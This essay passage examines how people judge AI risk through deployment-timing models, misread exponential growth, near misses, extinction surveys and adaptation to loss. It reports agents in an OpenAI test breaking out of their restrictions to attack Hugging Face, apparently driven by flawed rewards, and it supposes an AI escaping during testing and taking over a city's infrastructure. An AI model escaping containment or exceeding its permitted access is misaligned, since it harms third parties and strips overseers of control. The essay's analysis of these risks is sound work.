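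Real safety research would rarely settle the question in a year. Suppose the company's tests catch a dangerous system half the time and never raise a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 90 − 30 − 10 = 50, which is still better than deploying now. The tests have to catch at least one in six dangerous systems to justify the delay. They might catch fewer if the AI behaves well during tests and badly afterwards.

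Waiting also loses its value if a rival deploys a similar system in the meantime, because the loss of 600 then happens anyway if the system is dangerous. Even if the cautious company still gets its 100 when the system is safe, waiting is worth 90 − 60 − 10 = 20, the same as if the company had learned nothing. This is a good reason to want a pause that covers all competitors.

### Learning without waiting

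People can also learn about a technology by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of regulation, includes both learning by doing, which is risky because the technology is irreversible, and learning by waiting, which has a drawback because people are impatient. The paper says that, in hindsight, the 2023 open letter's call for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a lot.

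The lack of harm is weak evidence that deploying without waiting was the right choice. In the invented example, a company that doesn't wait does well nine times out of ten, even though waiting was the better choice. The paper also appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Its point about learning is stronger, because researchers in 2023 could not have studied how systems behave before anyone had built them.

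A company can try to get some of both by starting small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how firms adopt AI, and treats a pilot project as a way to learn what firms wouldn't learn by waiting. But it cautions that firms keep their options open only if the possible loss is limited and there is a real decision to make later. A law firm that tries a chatbot on ten old contracts probably meets both conditions. The possible loss isn't limited in a test of a system that might escape, and OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face.

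### Why are slow losses hard to notice?

People can only correct a mistake if they notice it in time. In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants series of numbers that grew exponentially and asked them to predict later values. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for example, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and five steps later the series reaches about 22,000. With growth like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give an answer less than a tenth of the correct one. Explaining exponential growth to them didn't help.

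Suppose a bank lets AI make 2% of its loan decisions without human review, then 4% the next year and 8% the year after. A manager who expects the share to keep rising by four points a year will predict 20% in three years. If it keeps doubling, it will be 64%. But no share can double for long, since it can't exceed 100%, so someone who assumes every early trend will continue exponentially will often be wrong too.

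John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney (2007) found a different error among graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked what would have to happen to emissions for the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to stop rising. Most students thought it could stop while emissions still exceeded what oceans and plants removed. But carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a stock, like water in a bath, and emissions and removals are flows, like the tap and the drain. A stock keeps rising as long as more flows in than out.

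Human expertise is also a stock. In an invented example, a tax office has 200 auditors who can work without AI. Each year, 20 leave and the office trains 20 more. After it adopts AI, it trains only 5 a year, so eight years later it has 80 such auditors. If the director then doubles training to 10, the number still falls by 10 a year, even though doubling sounds like a recovery. If she raises training to 30 instead, getting back to 200 takes twelve years. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that the decline could begin before AI can do the work, because firms and workers have less reason to invest in skills they expect machines to replace.

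Sterman and Booth Sweeney argued that such errors make people too willing to "wait and see" about climate change, because they expect to reverse the damage quickly once it becomes obvious. Emissions continue while people wait, so this is the opposite of the waiting in Arrow and Fisher's work. For AI, "wait and see" might mean delaying either deployment or regulation.

People could probably recognise a sudden loss of control, but in a gradual one they might lose influence they had never noticed. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that markets and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work. Companies need customers with wages to spend, for example, and governments need workers who pay taxes. People can easily overlook how much this dependence protects them because nobody has ever lived without it.

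Prosperity could also hide a loss of control. In one of the paper's scenarios, people keep their wealth or even get richer, perhaps through a basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Average income and economic growth would then look fine. A better warning sign might be the share of national income that goes to workers, which has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. But that share could fall for other reasons, such as weaker trade unions, and a stable share would not show that voters still controlled their government.

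Small steps can also be hard to reverse together even if each could be reversed on its own. If one of ten government offices hands its casework to AI and regrets it, it can borrow trained staff from the other nine. Once all ten have switched, no office has trained staff to lend, though the first few may have been right when they switched that they could go back.

The claim that a gradual loss of control would be effectively irreversible is still a prediction. Governments have taken back railways and broken up monopolies that had been powerful for decades. Kulveit and his co-authors would reply that those institutions still needed human workers, who could strike or refuse to cooperate. A gradual loss might also end suddenly. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes a scenario in which AI slowly weakens political and economic systems, making them more likely to collapse. People would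 notice the collapse, but perhaps too late to use the institutions they would need to recover.

### When do near misses reassure people?

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not, such as a hurricane that turns away from a city at the last moment. People can take it as evidence that they have little to worry about or that the danger is serious. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" when people conclude that they can withstand the hazard, and "vulnerable" when they conclude it nearly harmed them.

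Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that both members of the public and professional risk experts chose less flood insurance and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane if they had experienced a near miss than if they had not. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that some chose no insurance at all.

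Mentioning the harm that nearly happened can cancel this effect. In an experiment in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who read about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who read about no near miss or about one with obvious bad consequences. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general but not more willing to take risks. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied the same question in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, using a Caribbean cruise, an oil rig and a household facing a hurricane.

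These participants were reacting to written scenarios. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) examines responses to a real threat. The researchers interviewed 871 people in Florida in 2019 while forecasts showed the hurricane heading towards them, but it never made landfall there. When the researchers surveyed 255 of the same households a few months later, people were less worried about flooding. Worry naturally falls once a storm has gone, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the narrow escape made people complacent.

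Other research on real hazards is less discouraging. Dillon describes a study of South Carolina, where many people evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996 and the storm missed them. The false alarm had little effect on their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* reports that residents saw less risk after a fire had come close, yet planned to take more precautions than before. They may have been right that the risk was lower, if the fire had burned much of the nearby fuel. They may not have carried out their plans, but their responses show that people can feel safer and still intend to protect themselves.

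Organisations also struggle to learn from near misses. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. A later NASA study, described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety more relative to goals such as efficiency.

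Reassurance is sometimes reasonable, depending on what prevented the harm. A town's residents may feel relieved when the wind changes before a storm arrives, but they learn something useful about their sea wall only if it holds back a storm.

### How did people read the AI incidents of 2026?

In public, people mostly described the attack on Hugging Face as a near-disaster. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the company and "for the world", according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Booth (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid.

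Some facts support a calmer reading. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes a statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intruder. Hugging Face's own safeguards achieved this, rather than luck, but OpenAI's restrictions had failed, and Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The agents were also looking for information that would help them with their test, so the incident can't show whether the same defences would have stopped agents that were trying to do as much damage as possible.

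Some critics rejected the alarming description but still saw problems. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objected to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". She attributed the models' behaviour to badly designed rewards on a task they had been told to do, and said that few people understand the limits of isolated test environments. Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and that commentators had accepted the industry's story about how powerful the agents were.

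If these critics are right, better engineering might prevent a repeat, which is more hopeful than thinking nobody can contain such agents. But a badly restricted program can still do serious harm, so the incident was still a near miss. A former software developer reached a similar view in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026). Many of the doom scenarios did not persuade him, but he found the incident less reassuring the more he read, because he had always assumed that a test environment was isolated.

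All of this shows how companies, journalists and researchers interpreted the incident. Polls from September measured how worried Americans were about AI, but they don't seem to have asked whether people saw the attack as a lucky escape or a solved problem. The same report could also affect two readers differently. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, developed with 298 people, that measures a person's general tendency to find near misses alarming or reassuring. Participants' scores helped predict how they responded to a disaster scenario.

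In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) relays an Axios report that AI agents had caused at least tens of thousands of security incidents, most of them not known to have done real-world harm. This number also supports both readings, since an optimist could say that thousands of failures have led to no catastrophe, and a pessimist could say that there have been thousands of opportunities for one.

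A year without a catastrophe can be weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose there are 20,000 incidents in a year, each with an independent 1-in-20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of getting through the year without one is about 37%, so a clean record would not be surprising. If there are 60,000 such incidents the following year, the chance falls to about 5%. Real incidents vary in severity, so researchers would need to know what happened in each to estimate the danger.

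### Do people care whether a catastrophe is permanent?

Humanity could perhaps recover from a catastrophe that killed most people, but not from one that killed everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how much this matters to people, using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes:

1. There is no catastrophe.
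2. A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
3. A catastrophe immediately kills 100%.

Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between outcomes 1 and 2 or between outcomes 2 and 3. The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, but the second also involves the loss of every future generation. Anyone who considers the second difference greater is treating extinction as uniquely bad.

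The researchers gave different groups different versions of the question. The table shows the share who judged extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | UK public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| The original question | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
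| If humanity survives, it has a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people think mainly about the victims and neglect the long-term consequences unless something draws attention to those consequences. All the differences from the original question were statistically significant except the one for infertility in the United States. By contrast, 24 of 28 people whose most important cause was reducing such risks chose the second difference unprompted.

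But the reminder may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The original question also didn't say that the surviving 20% would recover, so some participants may have doubted it. And choosing the first difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone can believe that people dying is terrible but that it is no loss if future people never exist. In another of the team's studies, 183 Americans were close to neutral on whether an extra happy person makes the world better.

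A permanent loss of control might not kill anyone at first, so people who judge a catastrophe by its immediate victims could see little wrong with it. More hopefully, the British results on infertility suggest that people may think more about the future when there are fewer deaths to consider. This is only a hint, because universal infertility would end humanity, while a loss of control might not.

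More recent research suggests that few people are fatalistic about extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, and 92% said yes. In a second American sample, people thought governments could do the most (5.78 on a scale from 1 to 7) and typical citizens the least (3.04).

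The Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but they thought it would have to be 30% to become society's very highest priority. In a Chinese sample, the figures were 15% and 40%. The Americans' answers are hard to reconcile with others they gave. About 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority, yet 71% said the chance would have to be higher than their own estimate to justify that, so at least a third must have given both answers.

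In an experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. Half of the participants first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people, which lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But the extra question hardly changed how participants wanted to divide resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare. Convincing people that a loss of control would be permanent might likewise change how bad they say it is without changing what they want the government to do first.

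### Feeling better without regaining control

People can also be too pessimistic about recovery, at least from their own bad feelings. In 1998, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues published six studies in which people overestimated how long they would feel bad after events such as a break-up or a rejection by an employer. In one study, academics expected to be much less happy for several years if their university refused them a permanent post. But academics who had been refused one in the past five years were about as happy as those who had been given one. Gilbert and his colleagues argued that people overlook how good they are at coming to terms with bad news.

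Later research has qualified this. In 2012, Linda Levine and colleagues argued that people seem to exaggerate partly because of how researchers word the questions. When asked to predict their feelings, people think about the event, but when asked later how they feel in general, they also think about the rest of their lives. Some losses do have lasting effects. In a long-running German survey, people who had lost their jobs were still less satisfied with life, on average, after finding work again.

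The people in Gilbert's studies also lost one thing while the rest of their lives went on. If an uncontrolled AI kept making decisions that harmed people, they would have to keep adjusting to new losses. Still, his findings are a reason not to assume that everyone would be miserable forever under a system they could not overrule, particularly if it treated them well.

People could feel better after losing control to an AI without regaining that control. Suppose an AI takes over a city's housing, transport and water, and nobody can overrule it. Most residents are furious in the first year. Five years later, rents are lower, the trains run on time and people are as satisfied with their lives as they were before the takeover, but they still can't stop the AI if it decides to demolish their street.

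Contentment could make control harder to regain, because fewer residents would put up with months of late trains to take the system back. People can also stay stressed after an event is over, as some who lived near Three Mile Island did for years after the accident. A survey of how residents feel therefore can't show whether they have regained control. To find out, the city would have to try to reverse one of the AI's decisions.
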